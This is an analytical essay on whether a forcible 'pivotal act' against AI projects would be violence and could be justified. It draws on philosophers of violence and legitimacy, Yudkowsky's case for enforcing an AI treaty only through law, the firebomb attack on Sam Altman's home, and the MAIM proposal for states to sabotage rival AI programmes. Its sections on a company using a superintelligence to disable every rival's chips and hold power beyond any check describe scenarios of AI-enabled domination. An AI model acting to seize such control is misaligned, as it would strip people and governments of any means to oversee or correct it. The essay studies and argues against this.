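Some writers don't count a court-ordered seizure as violence, whatever the officers do, because the order makes it lawful. Coady calls this the legitimist view and thinks it leads to absurd results. If violence means illegitimate force, an authorised police beating isn't violent, and two legitimate states can fight a war without violence. On Coady's view, officers who seize chips are violent if they shoot a guard but not if they only take the chips away, whether or not they have a warrant. Yudkowsky instead distinguishes uses of force by whether people can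 predict and avoid them.

### If the chips also ran hospitals

Suppose an AI disables every advanced chip in a region, including some that run hospital systems. The attackers know this and don't want any patients to die, but some die anyway.

For Coady, the act was violent anyway because it destroyed property, but the deaths affect what kind of violence it was. *The Morality of Terrorism* (Coady 1985) gives the example of a freeway designer who has good statistical reason to expect fatal accidents on the road. The designer foresees the deaths but doesn't intentionally cause them. By the same reasoning, the attackers didn't intentionally kill the patients.

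A simple test is whether the plan would still have worked if every hospital had had a spare system. If so, the deaths weren't part of the plan. It would be different if the attackers kept hospitals offline until a rival government gave in, because the plan would then rely on the patients' suffering to put pressure on the government.

The freeway comparison favors the attackers, though. Drivers choose to use the road and benefit from it, and nobody knows in advance which of them will die. Patients on life support haven't chosen the risk, and the attackers could know where they are. Coady admits that the line between intended and merely foreseen harm isn't always easy to draw. English criminal law allows a jury to find that someone intended a death if it was a virtually certain result of their actions and they knew it was.

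The other definitions depend less on what the attackers wanted. Bufacchi's requires only a foreseeable violation, and Galtung's depends only on consequences. The WHO definition requires intentional use of force or power, but it doesn't require anyone to intend the injury. Under that definition, disabling chips that kept hospital patients alive is probably violence, but disabling chips that ran only AI training may not be.

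In 1998, the United States bombed a factory in Sudan that it suspected of making chemical weapons. *Morality and Political Violence* (Coady, 2007) reports a claim that the factory produced half of Sudan's medicine, including drugs for malaria and tuberculosis. Coady says that if this is true, the attack greatly harmed Sudanese civilians. He doesn't accept that the strike needed less justification than a war just because it was brief and the target couldn't fight back. A quick, one-sided attack on AI chips would need the same scrutiny.

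### Violence can still be right

Calling something violent doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Coady gives the example of a police marksman in Melbourne who, in December 1994, killed a man who had shot two strangers dead in the street and was still firing. The marksman used violence, and Coady thinks he was right to. Finlay places the word "violence" between "murder", which already implies that the killing was wrong, and "courage", which is praise. In Finlay's view, people should disapprove of violence unless someone gives a good enough reason for it.

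A softer word can make an act seem to need no justification. Coady complains that people say states use "force" while terrorists use "violence", even when both do the same things. He thinks "force" makes bombing sound like lifting protesters out of the way. Calling a pivotal act "forcible" could have the same effect.

Coady's definition of terrorism is also awkward for defenders of pivotal acts. It covers political acts, ordinarily by an organised group, that involve intentional severe damage to the property of non-combatants, or the threat of it. Coady says most people would call blowing up civil aircraft terrorism even if nobody's life was in danger. He also applies the word to governments. An attack on every chip in the world would probably qualify, unless every chip owner counted as a combatant.

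Another risk of a broad definition of violence is that people could use it to justify attacking AI companies. Galtung also describes "latent" violence, which is present when a situation is so unstable that people could easily end up much worse off. A race to build dangerous AI would fit that description. Someone could then claim that the companies are already being violent and that attacking them is only a response. Finlay mentions that the Red Army Faction, a West German militant group, used the idea of structural violence to justify targeting bankers. Galtung doesn't think his definition makes physical force easier to justify.

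### Defending other people

The strongest argument for a forcible pivotal act is that it defends everyone else from the people building dangerous AI. Ethicists usually judge violence in defense of others by whether it is necessary and proportionate, whether the threat is imminent, and whether the people harmed are morally liable to that harm. If a state carries out the attack, international law on the use of force also applies.

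Force is necessary only if nothing less harmful would work about as well. If lawful persuasion could still succeed, as Critch thinks, force isn't necessary yet. The requirement also applies to the attackers' methods. They shouldn't destroy chips they could switch off, and they must spare hospitals if they can. A more powerful AI makes the requirement harder to meet, because it would give its owners more alternatives.

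Proportionality compares the harm an act does with the harm it prevents. The test can rule out an act even when the harm to be prevented is human extinction, because the act may itself cause extinction. In the earlier invented example, the forcible act had a 40% chance of killing everyone, while each of the five projects had about a 26% chance over ten years. The act is disproportionate to the danger from any one project, so each developer could truthfully say that the attack was more dangerous than their own project. The act passes the test only if the attackers count the combined danger from all five projects, which is about 78%.

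Many self-defence laws require the threatened harm to be imminent, meaning about to happen. Harm from a company that is years away from AGI doesn't meet that requirement. Some ethicists think imminence matters only as a sign that force is necessary. Suppose a kidnapper tells his prisoner that he will kill her next week, and today is her only chance to escape. Few people would say she has to wait. Someone who expects a dangerous AI to be unstoppable once it exists could argue that humanity is in her position. But the prisoner knows what the kidnapper plans to do, whereas someone attacking an AI project would be relying on a forecast about a machine that nobody has built and whose builders would be trying to make it safe.

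### Developers who think their AI is safe

The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that people must be morally responsible for an unjust threat to be liable to defensive harm, meaning that harming them to stop the threat wouldn't wrong them. They don't have to be malicious. He imagines a careful driver who loses control of her well-maintained car in a freak accident and is about to hit a pedestrian. McMahan thinks she is liable because she chose to do something she knew carried a small risk to others. But if someone has secretly rigged a man's phone to set off a bomb when he makes a call, McMahan thinks the man isn't liable, because he had no reason to suspect anything.

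AI developers who don't believe they endanger anyone are somewhere between these two. They don't intend any harm and may have thought carefully about the risks, but they have heard the warnings. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They would have difficulty claiming to be like the man with the phone. A junior engineer who has looked at the arguments and finds them unconvincing has a better excuse, especially since experts disagree.

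Not everyone accepts McMahan's verdict on the driver, and killing a careful person over bad luck does seem harsh. The verdict is easier to accept if the harm is smaller. A developer might be liable to lose some chips without being liable to lose their life. McMahan also holds that people aren't liable to unnecessary harm, so a developer who would have stopped after a court order or a convincing demonstration isn't liable to be stopped by force.

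A worldwide attack on chips would mostly affect people who aren't developers. The hospital patients and people who bought graphics cards to play games aren't responsible for any threat. The attackers could justify harming them only as the lesser evil, which requires a much greater benefit than harming people who are liable would. In the invented example, the act improves everyone's chance of survival, including the patients', and the attackers might argue that this justifies it. But the patients who die when their machines stop get none of that benefit, and they didn't consent to the risk.

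The attackers would also knowingly risk everyone's lives. By McMahan's reasoning, this could make them liable to defensive force unless their act really was justified. That would depend on whether the other projects would have caused a catastrophe and whether the attackers' own AI would work, and the two sides would disagree about both. A rival that learned of the plan and thought the attackers' AI was the dangerous one could use the same argument to justify striking first.

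## Does it matter who does the stopping?

Most societies let only a few people use force, under rules published in advance, rather than letting everyone judge for themselves when to strike first. So a forcible pivotal act might be wrong for a private person or a company but right for a government. It might also be wrong for a world authority so strong that nobody could ever resist it.

### Force that people can avoid

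Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) starts with a remark he read as a child. The humorist P. J. O'Rourke wrote that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head. People who don't pay their taxes get a fine, people who don't pay the fine go to jail, and guards shoot people who try to escape. Yudkowsky took this to mean that government is violence. He still thinks that law rests on force, but he now thinks the form that force takes matters a lot.

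In a well-run state, people can predict when the state will use force and avoid it, and the state wants them to. Anyone who pays their taxes knows that nobody will shoot them over taxes. The force also comes from only a few sources, such as the country, the county and the city, whose rules are simple enough for almost anyone to learn. Bandits don't offer this kind of predictability. Yudkowsky grants that a bullet makes the same hole whoever fires it, and that predictable laws can be terrible. His example is a peasant who has to hand over two thirds of the harvest and gets little in return, but still has a way to stay safe. Yudkowsky thinks that most people who aren't political philosophers care a great deal about having that.

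He thinks how far a law should reach depends on who gets hurt. If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, the law should usually leave them alone. If it harms people nearby, as cigarette smoke does, different cities and countries can try different rules. A superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet, so a ban would have to work everywhere. He wants a ban that would gather the expensive chips used for large AIs into a limited number of datacenters under international supervision. MIRI has published a draft treaty along these lines.

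He also argues that private violence couldn't do the same job. If the head of Google DeepMind decided to close it, the owners would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips it would have bought. Researchers are all working on the same problems, so if one of them misses a discovery, another makes it a few months later. Preventing one coal-fired power plant leaves a bit less carbon dioxide in the air, but shutting down 5% of AI research would only slightly delay everyone's death, rather than save 5% of the people.

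Being desperate doesn't make an attack any more effective. Yudkowsky asks how sure you must be that your child has terminal cancer before you start killing puppies, and answers that it doesn't matter, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. Several readers disliked this comparison. Nobody thinks puppies cause cancer, but AI executives have some influence over AI, and an attacker would probably have that in mind.

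He prefers the example of nuclear weapons. In 1945, many people believed that every country would eventually get the bomb and that somebody would use it. They built an international system against proliferation instead of attacking the owners of uranium mines, and the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on much of it despite hating each other. Yudkowsky uses the same history to answer people who say that a ban on superintelligence would need a worldwide tyranny. The International Atomic Energy Agency has helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons without controlling people's daily lives.

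One commenter thought he was too dismissive of local action. The commenter argued that if Google were winning the race and its lab closed, the world might gain months to pass laws or make progress on alignment, and that each place that acts makes it easier for the next. Another replied that some local efforts help build a coalition while others, including political violence, damage it. This seems a better argument than saying local action is futile, since it holds even if a few months' delay would be valuable.

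### The airstrike sentence

In March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He meant a datacenter that defied an international ban. Opponents have since quoted him as calling for people to bomb or even nuke datacenters, and some have claimed that the article was a disguised incitement to private violence. Yudkowsky says they made these quotations up. He was writing about governments protecting a ban that already worked, and he points out that a lone attacker who destroyed one datacenter would leave all the others running.

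He has the stronger argument about incitement. In American law, since the Supreme Court's decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), advocating force counts as incitement only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. An article that asks governments to sign a treaty does not come close to meeting that test. He may be wrong, though, about why people misquote him. One commenter suggested that many of them were just relying on memory.

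The article is strong even when quoted accurately. It also said that governments should treat preventing extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should be willing to run some risk of such an exchange. The story about nukes also has a source, a podcast in early 2023 on which Yudkowsky imagined a surviving world where the United States and China had agreed to use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a cluster of chips. He later withdrew the remark. In the 2026 essay, he says that conventional weapons would be enough and that he is proud of humanity's taboo on using nuclear weapons first.

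He mentioned airstrikes because a treaty that nobody will enforce isn't a real treaty, and because countries that misread a threat can stumble into war. His example is Hitler, who supposedly read Britain's warnings about Poland himself and mistook their politeness for weakness. A commenter pointed out that Hitler actually relied on his foreign minister, Ribbentrop, who told him that the British were bluffing. A clearer threat might have helped in either case.

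Some people reject the distinction between lawful force and violence. They say that a person shot by the police is just as dead as a person shot by anyone else, and that a government's order didn't make American bombing in Vietnam nonviolent. In their view, anybody who supports an enforced treaty supports violence if diplomacy fails, and should admit it. Coady would agree with them that the word "violence" applies to lawful force. Yudkowsky largely makes the admission they want. He says it would be beneath his dignity to pretend that he isn't invoking force.

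His claim, then, is that it matters morally whether people can avoid the force. It clearly matters for a company under a licensing law, which can stay below the limit and keep its chips. But an airstrike fits his description less well than a tax does. A government can avoid a strike on a rogue datacenter by backing down, but the technicians and cleaners inside may have no say in that decision and may be unable to avoid the strike, even if they know it is coming.

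### Does a government's approval settle it?

The idea that a state has a monopoly on violence goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, he defined a state as a community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a territory. Others may use force only as far as the state allows, as when a householder fights off a burglar.

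Weber's definition describes states without endorsing them. By "legitimate" he meant that people generally accept the state's claim, whether from tradition, devotion to a leader or belief in legal rules. A dictatorship can meet this definition, so meeting it doesn't show that a government is right to use force. The definition does explain why governments treat private armies as a threat even when they share the army's aims. It also applies only within a territory. No state has a monopoly of legitimate force over the whole world, so calling one country's bombing of another's datacenter "enforcement" assumes more about the attacker's authority than using the word for police officers arresting a thief.

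The best reply to Yudkowsky was the first comment under his essay. The commenter accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but denied that punishment by states is always predictable and that force by anyone else is always vigilantism. The commenter argued that Parliament's force against King Charles I in the English Civil War was legitimate because Parliament kept to norms that the king was breaking, not because it was already part of the state. States can be capricious too, especially when the people in charge make exceptions to their own rules.

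Suppose a country requires a licence to train a large AI and lets companies challenge a refusal in court. The president lets a friend's company train without a licence, and sends officers to seize the chips of a competitor that has one. The seizure is wrong, so government office isn't enough to make force legitimate. Yudkowsky doesn't have to defend the seizure, because he limits his claim to states that work well, and this competitor couldn't have predicted or avoided it. The commenter can condemn it more directly, because the president broke the law.

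The two views differ over what the competitor may do next. If only fidelity to norms matters, the competitor's engineers could enforce the licensing law themselves by disabling the friend's computers. The friend would say that the engineers had misread the law and might disable their computers in return. Both sides could be sincere, and nobody would be in a position to decide between them.

In the English Civil War, both king and Parliament said they were defending the law. By the time Charles I came to trial in 1649, the army had kept out the members of Parliament who might have opposed the trial, the House of Lords had refused its consent, and the remaining members had declared that they could make law alone. Charles reasonably asked by what lawful authority they were trying him. Four years later, Oliver Cromwell used soldiers to shut down what was left of that parliament. Even if Parliament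 was defending the norms when the war began, it later stopped doing so. It was also a large public institution that had existed for centuries, so its example is weak support for a private attacker or a company acting in secret.

One commenter, discussing the American Revolution, asked whether the British Crown stopped being legitimate as soon as somebody could successfully rebel. Another answered that the colonists' leaders had claimed to defend particular rights under English law, and needed this claim if they wanted things like property rights to survive the revolution. If success were enough to make a ruler legitimate, any company with a decisive strategic advantage would have a right to rule.

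A reader from Russia found the difference between lawful and unlawful violence unintuitive, and later realised that this was because he lived there. He said that some Russian laws are deliberately so broad that nobody can avoid breaking them, even though the laws are public and come from a known source. The felony of fraud, for example, covers almost any commerce, and the authorities used it against the opposition politician Alexei Navalny after he began his investigations.

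This is a problem for a worldwide ban, because governments like Russia's would have to enforce it. The reader thought the ban might still work in Russia if somebody could convince Putin. But even if the enforcer holds office and sincerely believes in the rules, legitimacy also requires rules that people can keep and somebody other than the enforcer to judge whether they kept them.

### The attack on Sam Altman's house

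Yudkowsky posted the essay on 13 April 2026. Three days earlier, a man had thrown a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, setting an outside gate on fire. Authorities say the same man went to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later and threatened to burn it down, according to *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Newsmax. Nobody was hurt.

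Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas, and state prosecutors charged him with attempted murder of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and a security guard, among other crimes. Federal prosecutors also charged him. He had allegedly written about humanity's "impending extinction" and said he must lead by example if he was going to advocate that others kill. He pleaded not guilty in May, according to WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). In July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, and the man's lawyer said his client had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026).

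The lawyers disagree about what kind of act setting fire to the gate was, much as philosophers disagree about violence. The defence called it "a property crime at best" because nobody was injured (Bloomberg, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026), while the district attorney called it an attempt on Altman's life. It was violence by Coady's definition, whichever side is right.

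People who warn about AI condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said violence and intimidation have no place in the conversation about AI. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, said the suspect had no role in the group. He had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI are justified but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", according to Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with*.

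Yudkowsky added that he didn't want Altman to fear "fire in the night". He also accused some supporters of fast AI development of taunting people like him for not being violent, and told young readers that their opponents wouldn't taunt them this way if violence helped the cause. (A commenter explained that one of the posts he quoted was a joke making the same point he was.) He rejected the claim that warning people about extinction is a kind of terrorism because some disturbed person might act on it. He said that leaders of a movement should ask their followers to behave but can't be expected to succeed every time, and that society shouldn't let a possible madman decide what other people may discuss.

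Some readers were uneasy that Yudkowsky spent so long on whether violence works. A person who says only that terrorism would fail seems to leave open what they would do if it could succeed. Asked about this elsewhere, Yudkowsky pointed to his older essay. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) argues that people evolved to be good at convincing themselves that they should seize power for everyone's good, so anyone who reaches that conclusion should distrust it. One commenter suggested that the ordinary rule against murder should also hold in an emergency because people need to be able to trust each other then more than ever.

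### Would private violence work?

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* says that statistics favour nonviolent movements, especially in countries with functioning police, but doesn't say which ones. The best-known are in *Why Civil Resistance Works* by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, a 2008 article that became a book in 2011. They collected data on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or break away from a country. They counted a campaign as successful if it got what it had asked for and had visibly contributed to the result. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%.

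Chenoweth and Stephan think nonviolent campaigns succeed more often mainly because more people join them. Joining a march or a strike is easier than joining a guerrilla army, and their average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 participants, against about 50,000 for a violent one. Soldiers are also more likely to have friends and relatives in a large crowd, and may then refuse to shoot.

Critics argue that people may choose nonviolence where the government is already weak, and take up arms only where peaceful protest is hopeless, in which case the method didn't cause the difference in success. Studies can also easily miss small peaceful movements that the police crushed early. Riots and other unarmed violence often accompany campaigns that count as nonviolent, and Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018) found that riots in undemocratic countries tended to go with political liberalisation.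 Alexei Anisin (2020) argued that the original data left out cases and that campaigns with some unarmed violence did at least as well as purely peaceful ones. Chenoweth has reported that both methods have done worse since 2010, with nonviolent campaigns succeeding about a third of the time and violent ones less than a tenth.

We can't infer much from this about a single attack on one person's house, because most of the violent campaigns in the data were civil wars and insurgencies. Max Abrahms (2006) examined more comparable cases, 28 groups that the American government lists as terrorist organisations. They had achieved only 7% of their 42 policy goals, and groups that mainly attacked civilians did worst.

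A movement for an AI treaty also needs to win over voters and officials, not overthrow a government, so American protests of the 1960s are probably a better comparison. Omar Wasow (2020) found that nonviolent protests by Black Americans raised the Democratic vote in nearby counties, while violent ones pushed white voters towards the Republicans. Orazani and colleagues (2021) pooled laboratory experiments and found that reading about peaceful protests made people more favourable to the cause, while reading about violent ones had no clear effect.

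One commenter under Yudkowsky's essay had reviewed this literature and gave an 80% chance that violent protests don't work, 90% that peaceful ones do, and 40% that violence backfires. Others thought this was too confident, arguing that groups that win by violence tend to hide it afterwards and that nobody wants to publish a paper showing that violent protest works. One pointed to former members of the Weathermen, an American militant group that set off bombs in the 1970s, who later got good university jobs, though this doesn't show that the bombings achieved anything the group wanted.

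*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, another post on the forum, gives reasons against violence that are specific to AI. Companies under attack would become more secretive, cancel outside audits and treat employees who raise concerns as security risks. Frightened executives might speed up development, hoping that more powerful AI would protect them. A worldwide ban needs China, whose government tolerates no private violence and would probably stop talking to any movement connected with it. Opponents could also stage an attack and blame it on safety advocates.

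One reader objected that a violent faction could keep itself separate, and that violent environmental groups haven't much affected mainstream ones. Another noted that people who support terrorism were unlikely to correct the post's mistakes. Both complaints are fair, and several of the post's predictions are guesses, but an attacker would still need a good answer to nearly all of those predictions. Even a bigger and better organised campaign would need wide cooperation in secret, against the police and armies of several countries, whereas people can work for a treaty openly and in stages.

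A commenter pointed out another reason to avoid private violence even where it might succeed: violent movements end up in the hands of whoever is best at violence, and someone who could control a whole industry through fear may want a very different world from the one their supporters wanted.

### A company with the power of a state

Yudkowsky's main practical argument against private violence is that it is pointless because other AI projects would carry on. This doesn't apply to a company that could carry out a forcible pivotal act, which would stop all of them if it succeeded. A reader asked what people should do if legal means fail, and another replied that beating the American and Chinese militaries would be much harder than winning in the legislature. That is true for any group with ordinary weapons, but it might not be for a company with a superintelligence.

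So for a company, almost everything depends on whether people can predict the force and avoid it, which is the subject of the other half of the essay. A surprise attack fails this test badly because competitors have no rule to follow and no time to comply.

Suppose the company instead announces that, from next month, its AI will disable any computer that trains a model above a certain size. This is much better, because competitors can stay below the limit and keep their machines. But a second company could publish its own limit, and a third could forbid whatever the first two allow, and soon nobody could tell whose rule to follow. Yudkowsky's short list of sources is supposed to prevent this.

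The company's AI will also make mistakes. It might, for example, disable a supercomputer that a national weather service uses to forecast storms. If a government agency had done this, the weather service could go to court, get an order to restore the machine and claim compensation. With the company, it could only complain to the same organization that made the rule, decided who broke it and carried out the punishment.

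Companies answer to regulators, shareholders and courts because governments are stronger than companies. But as a commenter on Critch's post pointed out, a company that could keep every rival stopped would have to be stronger than the world's armies. Its own country's regulators could then restrain it only if it let them.

An AI developer could ask its government for permission first. On Weber's account, states can license other people to use force. They used to license privateers, privately owned ships that attacked enemy merchants, until most of Europe's powers gave up the practice in 1856. A licence would make the act more accountable at home, but it wouldn't give anyone in another country a vote or a hearing. Foreign governments would reasonably treat the attack as coming from the state that approved it.

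### When there is nobody else to turn to

A singleton could make one rule for everyone. Bostrom's *What Is a Singleton?* (2006) gives it two powers: it can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it can control the major features of its territory, including taxes and land allocation. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, and it could leave people free to live in very different ways. Bostrom thinks a singleton could solve problems that rival powers can't, such as arms races and war, and a race to build AGI is an obvious candidate. The drawback is that if the singleton goes bad, all of civilisation does too.

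A singleton would resemble a very large state, but there would be no one outside it to limit what it did. People can leave a bad state, as millions of East Germans did before their government built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to stop them. Other countries can shelter dissidents, refuse to trade and show people that life could be different. Some governments answer to an international court, as members of the Council of Europe do to the European Court of Human Rights. When all of this fails, outsiders sometimes end the regime by force, as the Allies did to Nazi Germany, Vietnam to the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, and Tanzania to Idi Amin in Uganda.

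| | Private attacker | Company with a dominant AI | State under law | Singleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could stop AI everywhere | No | Possibly | Only with other states | Yes |
| Gives people a rule to follow | No | If it chooses to | Yes | If it chooses to |
| Independent appeal | No | Only if it obeys the courts | Yes | Only if it sets one up and obeys it |
| Outside power that could stop it | Police | Perhaps none | Other states | None |

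The company's column is close to the singleton's. Anyone who can hold off the world's armies can also collect taxes. The company's owners might say that they want only to prevent dangerous AI and would never claim taxes or land, but that restraint would be their choice.

The philosopher Philip Pettit explains why that choice isn't enough. In *Republicanism* (1997), he says that one person dominates another by having the power to interfere in their choices arbitrarily, meaning without having to take account of their interests or views, even if the power is never used. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but only while the master stays kind, and the slave will probably work hard to keep him that way. In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit uses an example from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald adores his wife Nora and lets her do almost anything she wants, but the law and custom of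 the time would let him stop her whenever he liked, so Pettit says she isn't free.

Law can interfere with people without dominating them if they share control over it, which means they can vote out the lawmakers, challenge decisions in court and complain in public without fear. They can then regard a decision that goes against them as bad luck rather than a sign that somebody is their master. A worldwide AI ban could pass this test in principle, and so could Bostrom's world republic, as long as its own institutions were strong enough to restrain it without outside help. A company that melted everyone's chips would fail the test even if it was wise and generous from then on, because the people affected would have no control over it.

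Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer disagree with Pettit. They argue that people's freedom depends on how likely interference is, so people lose very little freedom to a master who almost certainly won't interfere. On this view, the owners' characters would matter a great deal, but outsiders have little way of judging them, let alone the characters of whoever inherits the power. Thomas Simpson (2017) objects that any group strong enough to restrain the powerful could also combine to dominate somebody. That is a reason to doubt that any society can remove domination completely, but it doesn't make a society with many competing powers equivalent to one with a single power that nobody can resist.

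A harder objection is that people might reasonably prefer a kindly master to extinction. The companies racing to build AGI are also poorly placed to complain about domination. If the warnings are right, they are imposing a risk of death on billions of people who have no control over their decisions, so Pettit's reasoning counts against them too. But it matters a great deal whether the rescuers would give up their power once the danger had passed, and if nobody could make them do it, the people they had saved would have to rely on their promise.

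## What happens when states sabotage a rival's programme?

A successful pivotal act leaves one group able to stop everyone else. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang describe an arrangement in which several states can stop one another. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

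Suppose China learns that the United States is close to superintelligence. If the Americans lose control of their AI, it may kill everyone, including the Chinese. If they keep control, they may soon have weapons that China can't resist, perhaps including a way to neutralise its nuclear forces. American promises wouldn't help much, because China would have no way to enforce them afterwards. So China would rather disable the project first. The Americans can predict this, so they don't start such a project. The same reasoning applies with the countries swapped.

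The main fear in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do all the research needed to build the next generation of AIs. The United States and China may now be only months apart in AI development, but if research ran ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the current pace.

The threat is supposed to escalate in steps, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down. For this to work, states have to see what their rivals are building, agree roughly on which projects are intolerable, and remain able to disrupt them. The proposal is therefore to build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer civilians, and not to armour them heavily. It is odd to ask governments to leave their most valuable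 computers open to attack on purpose.

| | Forcible pivotal act | MAIM | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can strike | One group with a large lead | Several states | Several states |
| What triggers a strike | Rival projects exist | A rival tries for AI dominance | A nuclear attack |
| Needs a powerful AI | Usually | No | No |
| Success looks like | The rivals have stopped | Nobody tries, nobody strikes | Nobody strikes |

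The third row shows an advantage of MAIM. States already have spies, hackers and missiles, so nobody has to trust an untested AI to work the first time. But if the threat fails to deter a rival and a state carries it out, the result looks a lot like a forcible pivotal act. The attacker has stopped a rival without its consent, and the threat doesn't oblige the attacker to give up the AI project it still has.

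### Where is the line?

A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, but AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, ask which step China is supposed to react to if the United States moves gradually towards superintelligence. A careful rival could keep each step too small to seem worth a war.

Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that this is about as late as anyone could react, and that a recursion might be over before a rival noticed it. He also explains why it's hard to draw the line earlier. An AI that is very good at ordinary programming will probably be good at AI research too, its makers can't predict exactly what it will be able to do, and they often find ways to make it more capable after training. An earlier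 line would therefore cover a lot of commercial software.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and the threat still seems to deter. Rivals can clarify vague lines by talking to each other or, if that fails, by signalling with a small act of sabotage.

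The comparison with a cyberattack is weaker than it seems. If someone shut down the American power grid, everybody would know, and they could argue only about whether it was bad enough to justify a response. But a rival might not know whether a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, was happening. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that its early stages have arguably begun, because AI coding agents now do so much of the engineering. If so, it has been unclear for some time whether states have crossed the line.

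### Can each side see what the other is doing?

Spies can count chips and data centres. They can't easily count better ideas. Jason Ross Arnold makes this point in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), using the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it had needed much less computing than comparable American models. (Hendrycks is editor-in-chief of AI Frontiers, which published both this criticism and his reply.)

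A state can also misjudge a rival's programme. A country that buys a lot of advanced chips for a national cloud service may look as if it is racing to superintelligence. A country may also spread false information to seem further behind than it is. The research takes place in many laboratories, and a spy close enough to judge a project's progress can probably steal from it, so the victim will have trouble telling monitoring from theft.

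A hypothetical example shows how serious false alarms could be. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance each year of making a real bid for dominance. Your spies would detect 90% of real bids, but they would also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Over a hundred years, you would expect 4.5 true alarms and 9.5 false ones. Even with spies this good, if you attacked after every alarm, about two thirds of your attacks would be mistakes.

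Under the proposal, the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs the threat to get inspections but can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see. It could threaten something else, such as unrelated industries, but that would be a broader kind of blackmail. He may overstate the problem somewhat, since Iran accepted intrusive nuclear inspections in 2015 after years of economic sanctions. But most of the world's large economies imposed those sanctions together, and it would be much harder to put similar pressure on China or the United States.

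### Would the threat stop anybody?

In a 2025 paper, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, three analysts at the think tank RAND, noticed that a state has little reason to give up its project if sabotage is all it risks by going ahead. It loses the project either way, so it may as well try.

Suppose a government values winning the race at 100 and thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of escaping sabotage. Trying is then worth 10 on average, and stopping is worth 0. To deter the government, a rival would have to punish each failed attempt with a loss of more than about 11, on top of the loss of the project. If winning means permanent security and losing means subjugation, the government may value winning at far more than 100, and the punishment would have to be larger too.

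Abecassis borrows deterrence theory's distinction between "denial", which means making an action likely to fail, and "punishment", which means making a rival suffer for it even if it succeeds. Denial is usually less provocative, but he doubts that sabotage can deny anyone superintelligence, because developers can restart from a saved copy of a model. In the tabletop exercises he knows of, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other covertly. This slowed both sides, but he hadn't yet seen a game in which it halted AI development. Games are weak evidence, and he says his sample is small. Still, if he is right, MAIM has to rely on punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

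Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence first might be able to block the attack altogether.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to race. The rival would have to divert money and effort from research to protection. If it armoured its data centres and refused to negotiate despite repeated warnings, everyone would know what it intended and could consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja don't say what these steps are, and they don't expect a state to go that far if it foresees the response.

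This is a more modest claim than the name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" suggests. If both sides can only slow the race down, it will still end eventually. The delay is valuable if someone uses it to solve alignment or negotiate a treaty, and the proposal does express the hope that inspections and agreements will replace bare threats.

### Who strikes first?

A state can deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that risking American domination was less bad than risking nuclear war. The United States could also promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, which would be dangerous but, in Wildeford and Delaney's view, not obviously worse than MAIM without agreed red lines.

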